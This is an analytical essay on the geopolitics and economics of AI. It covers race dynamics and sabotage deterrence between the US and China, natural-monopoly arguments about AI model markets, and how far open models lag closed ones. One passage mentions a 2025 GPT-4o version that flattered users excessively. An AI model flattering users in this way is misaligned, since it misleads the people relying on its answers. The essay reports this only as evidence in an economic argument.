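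A state that is falling behind may have reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly", which is why they oppose any attempt to win one. They argue that a state that races ahead endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI, so the rivals will try to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as having insiders tamper with training data, then to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)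 also describes a standoff based on the threat of sabotage as a possible default.

The nuclear age gives this prediction partial support. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not do it. Covert sabotage is easier to find, such as the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Between the United States and China, then, covert sabotage seems more likely than missile strikes. Deterrence would also be harder to manage than with nuclear weapons, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest inspections and a shared understanding of which actions would provoke which response.

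The argument for seeking a decisive lead in AI also gives rivals a motive to attack before the lead is complete, and the more convincing the argument is, the stronger that motive becomes. Rivals have little reason to attack if the argument is unconvincing, but then the lead is also less worth having.

Amodei's coalition of democracies might weaken that motive, because a state that can hope to join has less reason to attack. In the version he set out in June 2026, the coalition would admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. However, members would have to renounce AI-powered repression, which is probably the condition China's leaders would find hardest to accept. Amodei also doubts that anyone could enforce an agreement to stop, so he sees a Chinese lead, not mutual restraint, as the alternative to an American one. Hendrycks and colleagues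 agree that treaties without verification are ineffective, but they think the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections.

### Buying time to make AI safe

The remaining argument is that developers in a close race cannot stop to check their work. It appeals even to people who fear AI more than they fear China. Amodei argues that if the democracies keep advanced chips out of China for a few years, they gain a buffer they can "spend" on building AI more carefully. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he gave the example of a country two years ahead that uses six months of its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner similarly spoke of "cashing in" part of a lead, and thought that a two-month lead would leave no margin.

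*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which precautions slow teams down. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

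Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The teams have no reason to cut further when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole range of skill, the chance of disaster is:

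| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Full enmity (*e* = 1)** | 50% | 80% |
| **Half enmity (*e* = 0.5)** | 0% | 60% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. Knowledge can also increase the danger, raising the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent when the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. But more rivals can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

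Both sides can cite the main result. A government that declares AI a prize may prompt others to start their own projects, which adds teams and probably enmity. A government that gives away its best models and methods may also add teams, because more countries can then compete at the frontier. Armstrong and colleagues recommend persuading groups to merge, and they list sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity.

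Amodei's buffer corresponds to the lead in the version where every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and its safety is *s* = Δ/*e* (again with a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, its safety is 0.5. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.25, which would make winning worth 0.25. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), so the runner-up has no reason to try. A bigger lead does make the race safer, as Amodei says, but if chip controls double both the lead and the enmity, safety doesn't change.

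The lead in that formula is over the nearest rival of any nationality, and an American laboratory's nearest rival may well be another American laboratory. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Shutting China out does not change the race among companies, and without rules at home the buffer may go unused. Amodei accepts this and wants industry standards and regulation to govern competition inside the democracies, but he admits that American policymakers have largely rejected his proposals. He can still reply that a lead has to come before regulation, because opponents of American AI laws say that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down. He told ChinaTalk that this objection was "absolutely correct", but a lead over China would make it wrong.

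### Who benefits from talk of a race

Companies have used the contest with China to get things they wanted anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page advertisement telling him "America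 Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against trying to win sole control.

A standfirst in the Financial Times' *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025) called the idea of an end-of-times battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool". The lobbying is easier to establish than the delusion. Companies with opposite interests use the same goal of an American win to argue for incompatible chip policies. Anthropic says America wins by keeping chips from China, which also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Critics have connections as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two research organisations that it lists among the influences on the Biden administration's thinking.

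The more damaging evidence against the idea of an AGI race concerns China. The country's most comprehensive AI plan does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to gather computing power for a single large project. Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection in 2024, when he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI. That may be true, but it means that neither Chinese indifference nor Chinese effort could count as evidence against his view. Talk of a race could also help bring one about. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line about global dominance in the US AI Action Plan had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

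### Secure supply without a final winner

A government can reject all of this, and expect no one to win, but still want some AI of its own for the same reason it wants gas in storage and a domestic source of antibiotics. A supplier could refuse to deliver at a bad moment, a possibility that foreign customers of Anthropic had to consider after the US order of June 2026. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that companies could do the same to weaker states in a dispute by cutting off their access to data, compute or models. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a race, but they still want the United States to make advanced chips at home because so much of the supply comes from Taiwan.

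It is harder to say how much independence would be enough. For Tugendhat and Ahlberg, a sovereign state can design, train, run and secure the most capable systems for defence and other sensitive work "without external permission or dependence". Hardly any country except the United States and China could meet that standard, and even the United States depends on Taiwan. Governments don't usually demand this much independence in other essential goods. A country without gas fields can sign contracts with several suppliers and fill its storage tanks. The equivalent in AI would be a domestic data centre, an open-weight model and enough engineers to keep both working. That would be worse than the best American service but much cheaper than competing with it.

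The main objection to such insurance is its cost, since a country may pay for chips that become obsolete before any emergency arrives. The insurance conflicts little with sharing while chips are plentiful, because one country's reserve takes nothing from another's, and countries that publish open-weight models make everyone else's insurance cheaper. A shortage could create a conflict, as it did in 2021, when vaccines were scarce and several governments held back exports until they had enough for their own citizens. A government short of compute could likewise restrict exports to supply its own hospitals and power grid. If supply were its only concern, it would have no reason to keep the restrictions after the shortage ended.

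## Whether the market for AI models tends to monopoly

Graylin expects the users of AI to gain more than its builders, which can happen only if customers can choose among several good suppliers. The economic argument for winning the AI race assumes instead that the leader will not have to share the market. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many companies can survive by selling AI models.

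### The test for a natural monopoly

Economists write the test for a natural monopoly as an inequality. If C(Q) stands for the cost of supplying a quantity Q, one firm is cheaper than two when

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose a company pays a fixed cost F to train a model and a running cost c for each query. Two companies that answer Q₁ and Q₂ queries pay 2F + c(Q₁ + Q₂) in total, because each has to train its own model. A single company that answers all the queries pays F + c(Q₁ + Q₂). This is F less, so a single company is cheaper whenever training costs anything.

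AI models therefore pass the test for natural monopoly, but so do novels, films and video games, and no publisher or studio has ended up with the whole audience. The formula shows only that a second company repeats some of the first one's spending. Whether it can still cover its costs depends on how large the fixed cost F is compared with what customers pay.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) centres its argument on this comparison. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, are responding to other legal scholars who want governments to regulate AI companies like railways and power grids. Goldstein and Salib estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, that answering queries costs about $5 billion, and that the company's yearly revenue is over $10 billion. On those figures, training is a minor expense.

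The accounts Anthropic published in the autumn of 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public, suggest a different balance. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter and spent $17.5 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, which covers both training and running models. The trade magazine R&D World cites an estimate by the analysts SemiAnalysis that Anthropic keeps more than 70 per cent of its revenue from running models after paying for the machines. If so, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on running models in the quarter and about the same on training and research.

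| | OpenAI, 2025, from Goldstein and Salib | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed cost (F)** | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| **Running cost** | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Revenue** | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| **Total cost with one firm** | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| **Total cost with two firms** | $7 billion | $15 billion |
| **Extra cost of the second firm** | 17% | 50% |
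| **Identical firms the revenue could support** | 5 | 2 |

The last row is the revenue left after running costs, divided by F. The split between fixed and running costs in the 2026 column is uncertain. Anthropic had to rent machines on expensive short-term contracts that quarter, so its running costs were probably higher than SemiAnalysis assumed in May, which would make the fixed part smaller. At the 44 per cent margin that PitchBook (2026) estimated for the second quarter, running the models would have used nearly all the compute, which is hard to believe because Anthropic was also training new ones. Two omissions have the opposite effect and make the ratio too high. The fixed cost leaves out researchers' pay, and as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains, Anthropic's revenue includes the share that its cloud partners keep.

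Goldstein and Salib's figures also look low in hindsight. OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, nearly six times the $6 billion in the table. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading companies' losses to heavy investment in research and growth rather than to unprofitable finished models. They may well be right, but a company that stopped doing research would soon be selling an outdated model, so research is part of the fixed cost of staying at the frontier.

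Growth in demand may not make room for more companies either. The economist John Sutton showed in the 1990s that where firms compete by spending on research or advertising, the leaders spend more as the market grows, and the number of firms can stay small. You's figures fit that pattern, with Anthropic's compute bill rising from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

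The numbers of firms in the table are upper limits, because they assume that a new company would not push prices down. If models were interchangeable, two companies would undercut each other until the price barely covered running costs, and neither would earn back what it spent on training. Goldstein and Salib think AI companies avoid this because their products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Others use one for code and the other for mathematics, and may keep paying for both. A margin of 70 per cent on running models suggests they are right so far, at least about the best models.

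The market for frontier models has room for a few companies, though probably not many. Nothing in the arithmetic implies that only one can survive, so to become a monopoly, a company would need an advantage that grows with its size.

### User data and network effects

User data is the usual reason given for why the market might tend to monopoly. Zhang and Zhang describe a loop in which users generate data, the data improves the models, and better models attract more users. Tejas Narechania, an American law professor, argued in 2022 that the first successful application gets fresh data from real customers before any competitor does, while its average cost per query keeps falling. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extended the argument to the whole industry, from chips to applications. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra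 have warned that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

Goldstein and Salib doubt the data loop, in which more users generate more training data, making the model better and attracting more users. In a telephone or social network, each new user is someone the others can contact, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Chatbot users benefit from one another only through training data, and each extra batch of similar data improves a model less than the one before. Too much of it can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, which Goldstein and Salib take as a warning against training too heavily on what users like.

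Goldstein and Salib add that the main method of improving models no longer needs users. In reinforcement learning, engineers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. A company gets ahead by designing good problems and practice environments, which it can do without customers. Goldstein and Salib note that Korinek and Vipra, and most others who feared a natural monopoly, wrote before this method became the main one.

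The argument is weaker for work that no computer can check. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, and concede that data from real use might matter again there. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, thinks most future gains lie in this kind of work, in records of how experts decide and whether they proved right. But hospitals, banks and engineering firms hold those records, and he reports that they are increasingly wary of handing them to AI companies. If he is right, data will give many organisations an advantage in their own fields but no one a general lead.

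### What it costs to follow

A leader also has to worry about companies that arrive later and spend much less. Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model, DeepSeek-V3, for just over $5 million, and it released the weights.

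Part of the saving came from waiting. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and at that rate the $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million. DeepSeek's figure was even lower, but it covers the training run and leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this criticism but reply that OpenAI's figure has similar gaps and that, now the research exists, anybody can train a comparable model for around $5 million.

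They compare this to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months. A second company could soon lay a parallel line for very little, so the first would never have a secure monopoly. The comparison works if passengers are content with the same line, but the leading AI companies keep building bigger models. According to another Epoch estimate, which Goldstein and Salib cite, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months.

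Suppose the leader's spending on each new model keeps doubling every eight months, while the cost of matching any given model keeps halving. If the leader spends $1 billion on a model now, it will spend $2 billion on the next one in eight months, when a follower can match the first for $500 million. Eight months after that, the leader will spend $4 billion and the follower $1 billion. The follower always spends a quarter as much as the leader, but its own costs also double every eight months, rising from $500 million to $32 billion in four years. Following can therefore stay cheap relative to leading while fewer and fewer companies or countries can afford it. A country that is content with an old model's abilities, however, can get them for less every year.

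Followers may also depend on the leaders more than the cost figures suggest. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that if the reports of distillation are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". He adds that Chinese laboratories may have state support whose size outsiders can't estimate. If followers do rely on distillation, a leader that stopped selling access to its best model would make it harder for them to keep up. Interconnects (2026) expects the leading laboratories to do something like this, by offering their best models to outside developers later than to their own products.

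Open models also depend on companies being willing to give them away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from the model-hosting site Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to a model's owner. Firms that release their weights must therefore be counting on later gains. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) suggested that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that releases models to hurt its rivals. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have since taken on much of that role. Their motives may last for years, but a country that relies on free models could lose access to new ones if these companies change strategy.

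### One scaling law, two conclusions

Goldstein and Salib have a further reason to expect followers to stay close, which is the way performance depends on compute. Developers measure a language model by its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss falls as a small power of the compute used in training, a regularity that people in the field call a scaling law. With the exponent they estimated, about 0.05, the formula is

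loss = k × compute^(−0.05)

where k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by only 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 per cent. A follower that can afford a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with a loss just 12 per cent higher, even if its methods are no better.

Dario Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same law. In an August 2026 post, he wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", and attributed this mostly to "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". He did not spell out the steps, but the formula can be read as supporting his conclusion. Each further 11 per cent requires ten times as much compute, so soon only the owner of the most chips can take the next step.

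The formula does not show which of these readings is right, because it does not measure what a drop in loss is worth. For some work, such as translating a menu, small differences in quality hardly matter. In long tasks they can multiply. If one model gets 99 steps in 100 right and another 98, and neither can correct its mistakes, the first will finish a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and the second 13 per cent. Nobody can work out those error rates from the loss, so settling the question requires evidence about what customers need and what they will pay for it.

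If most of the money goes to tasks where last year's model is good enough, as Catalini expects for much of the economy, companies that trail the leader will take most of the market. If it goes to long and difficult tasks, the company with the most compute can keep charging a premium. Interconnects calls coding agents the first area where a very large market keeps paying a lot more for better intelligence. Coding is only one area, but it is important because AI companies hope coding agents will speed up their own research.

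Prices give evidence for both sides. Goldstein and Salib point to a steep fall in the price of top models in 2025, when OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for o3 and then $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model.

But falling prices do not prove strong competition, since even a monopolist usually passes on part of a fall in its costs. Margins are better evidence. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on running its models had risen from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent by May 2026, and later put the margin on one model, Opus 4.8, above 85 per cent. Anthropic's costs must have fallen faster than its prices. Together, the figures suggest that the newest abilities are expensive at first and then become much cheaper, so how much a leader can earn depends on how long the high prices last.

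Anthropic does not seem to expect ordinary scaling to keep it ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company with a secure lead would have less reason to stake its business on this plan.

### Why customers stay with closed models

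Lock-in can keep customers with a company even after rivals have caught up. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) looked for signs of this in data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through a single connection. The study recorded each model's price and how much text it processed every day from May to September 2025, and matched the models to their scores on public benchmarks.

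Open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and, weighted by use, cost about a sixth as much. Yet closed models processed roughly 80 per cent of the text and collected 96 per cent of the revenue. Many developers were paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that if all of them had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent, saving about $24.8 billion a year across the whole market.

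The price gap arose because only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft could sell access to GPT-5, whereas 16 companies were running DeepSeek-V3 and competing for its users. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in a brand, poor information and unease about foreign models as possible reasons developers paid the higher price, but say they cannot separate these with their data. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that people "build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model", and that moving may therefore be cheaper in the long run but is costly at first.

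Lock-in is probably not the main reason these customers chose closed models. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and its users can try another model by changing little more than a name in their code, though they may have to rewrite and retest their prompts. They are also presumably the customers keenest on open models, so if they still chose closed ones, the benchmarks may have missed something that mattered to them. In one September week, Anthropic earned about 62 per cent of the revenue that the ten largest model makers took on the platform, though its models were not the cheapest or always the highest-scoring. If they performed better on long programming tasks, that would explain its share without assuming that developers were mistaken, and the $24.8 billion estimate would be too high.

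The sample covers just under 1 per cent of the market and leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also more than a year old, which is a long time in this market.

More recent evidence suggests that customers do switch providers, or at least that companies fear they will. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 144 per cent in the second. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions seasonal effects. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. Firms do not usually offer discounts to customers who cannot leave. But growth of 47 per cent in three months does not suggest that customers left in large numbers,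 and the slowdown may partly reflect new customers choosing competitors rather than existing ones leaving.

Switching may well get harder. Changing a bare model is easy compared with replacing an assistant that remembers two years of a user's projects, or an auditor-approved agent with access to a firm's files, calendar and payment system. Large customers also sign contracts for a year or more in return for lower prices. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) points out that whoever controls the connection between a model and the applications built on it can change its terms. When OpenAI altered access to its GPT-3.5 models, hundreds of applications had to make a costly migration.

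A customer's strongest tie may be to its cloud provider rather than to the model maker. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A bank that buys Claude through its Amazon account can switch to another company's model there and keep the same bill, security arrangements and stored data, but leaving Amazon would be much harder.

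### Models, clouds and chips

Azoulay and his co-authors argue from this kind of dependence that the market will concentrate. In the 1986 framework they use, by the economist David Teece, an inventor profits if it can stop others from copying the invention or if it controls the complementary assets, the other things anyone needs in order to profit from it. Azoulay and his colleagues think patents and secrecy protect AI models poorly, but they list six complementary assets that incumbents hold: compute, the capacity to serve models to customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback. They predicted that a handful of large firms would control the models and that newcomers would build applications on top, much as app developers do on other companies' smartphones.

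Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and had the money and machines to exploit it, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it, as Goldstein and Salib emphasise. They needed help from large technology companies, though. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. Entry has also become far more expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and a start-up could not repeat Anthropic's rise today on the few hundred million dollars that paid for its compute in 2023.

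Catalini starts from the same framework as Azoulay and colleagues but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He agrees that models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so value will move to whoever owns the scarce assets that complement them, as he thinks it did with steam and the railways. But he expects those assets to have many owners. Firms with their own data and customers could combine them with cheap open models and match frontier models on the tasks they care about. Chips and data centres may stay concentrated, he writes, but they do not have the extreme winner-takes-all tendency of software, because their bottlenecks are "physical, visible, and investable" and investors can see from high prices where to build.

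There is little doubt that the markets for AI chips and cloud computing are concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and only Samsung makes comparable chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the smallest circuits. Brookings puts the top three companies' share of cloud computing at roughly two-thirds. Goldstein and Salib see no monopoly in AI models, but they agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

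Open-weight models do not change this, and may strengthen it. Amodei argues that they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". If a model is free, two firms can own identical copies, but the one with 100 times as many chips can run 100 times as many copies. Chip and cloud companies seem to see their interests in a similar way, since they gain when the software that needs their computing power is free. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights, which Nvidia and Amazon signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI signed later, so this explanation does not fit every signatory.

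Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models, but his claim is narrower than some of his critics think. Fortune reported in August 2026 that he distinguishes a tendency to concentrate economic power from only one or a few companies existing. In a July statement on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

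Catalini thinks regulation is the most likely route to a real monopoly. If safety rules demand a large staff of lawyers and testers, or cap what open models may do, compliance becomes a complementary asset that only the biggest laboratories own. Amodei replies that the rules he has supported exempt smaller companies. For example, SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic backed, has a threshold of $500 million. Such an exemption protects start-ups well enough, but on the figures above, a company trying to reach the frontier would pass the threshold long before it caught up.

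Whether Azoulay's or Catalini's prediction proves more accurate depends on how quickly others can build what Nvidia, TSMC and the three large cloud providers now supply. Google already designs its own AI chips, and AMD competes with Nvidia. Anthropic spreads its orders among several suppliers, which lets it bargain. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a draft of its filing listed $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom. However, most of these alternatives belong to companies that were already giants, and the same Taiwanese factories often make chips for different designers.

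Catalini concedes that scarcity may increase concentration in the short run, and new chip factories take years to build. Until there are enough of them, a government with authority over a few chip companies can influence who trains and runs large models. Amodei wants the United States to use that authority against China, which he says cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips. A state that wants to reserve AI for its own side can therefore do more by controlling chips than by controlling models, which rivals can approximate at a fraction of the cost.

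## How long a lead in AI lasts

Rivals can copy a leading model for much less than it cost to make, but copying takes time. Analysts usually measure this lag by taking a follower's newest model, finding the date when a leader first released something as good, and counting the months between. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. Including China's closed models does not seem to change the estimated gap much. In data from the research group Epoch AI, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released three weeks later.

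### How analysts count the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the best public models. So among open models, the United States trails China by about three months.

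The 93-day figure depends partly on the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

Raschka's method also tends to understate the lag. He counts from the release of the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open one, and closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in January, its successor scores 340 in September, and an open model scores 305 in November. No closed model reached 305 before September, so his method puts the open model two months behind, although it barely beats a model that is ten months old. A straight line between the two closed scores would pass 305 in February, which would make the lag nine months.

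Something like this may have happened with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, which combined several benchmarks, found no open model equal to GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests so that it can compare models that were given different ones. Epoch found that open models released since January 2026 were on average four months behind, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This average is much more certain than the lag of any one model. In April, Epoch gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a likely range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, then eight months old, had 150.0, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6, had 158.2. Taken at face value, this range means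 Kimi could be more than eight months behind or not behind at all, though some of the error probably affects Kimi's and OpenAI's scores equally.

A general index can also hide how well followers do on tasks they were not trained for. Developers can train their models on public benchmark questions, or on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis had only about 110 data points, but a smaller lag on public questions is what one would expect if followers tune their models to them.

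Tests of particular skills give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A month earlier, Epoch found a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, a skill that few developers probably had in mind.

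The most detailed cybersecurity test is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Some tasks were within reach of a data analyst, and others would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this task as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no one defending it. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best out of them.

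Three months is therefore near the low end of the estimates. Six months or more is a safer guess for a skill that followers have not specifically trained for.

### The lag since 2023

In July 2023 Meta's Llama 2, then the leading open model, scored 40 on SemiAnalysis's combined scale, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not even OpenAI's best model. Open models took another year to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Later estimates are much shorter:

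| Date | Open model | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 months | SemiAnalysis |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
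| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The rows before October 2026 describe models that newer ones have since replaced. They suggest that followers gained ground quickly until about January 2025 and that the general lag has stayed at three or four months since then. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and a shorter one in the summer of 2026. It warned that the shorter lag did not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded.

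### Why followers catch up

Followers learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes just from knowing that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that working from users and did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, 130 days after o1-preview and described its method in a paper that any laboratory could use. Those who start later also benefit from better training methods, which helped to make DeepSeek-V3 so cheap.

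People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where some had helped discover the scaling law. Weights can leak too. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins a timeline of important open-weight models with LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023 for approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online.

Distillation is now the most disputed of these routes. The follower asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves it the expensive work of finding good answers itself. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale, and that it lets them build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. Anthropic thinks distillation can bring China "within a few months of the US frontier" but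 cannot help it catch up completely or take the lead. It wants the US government to deter the practice.

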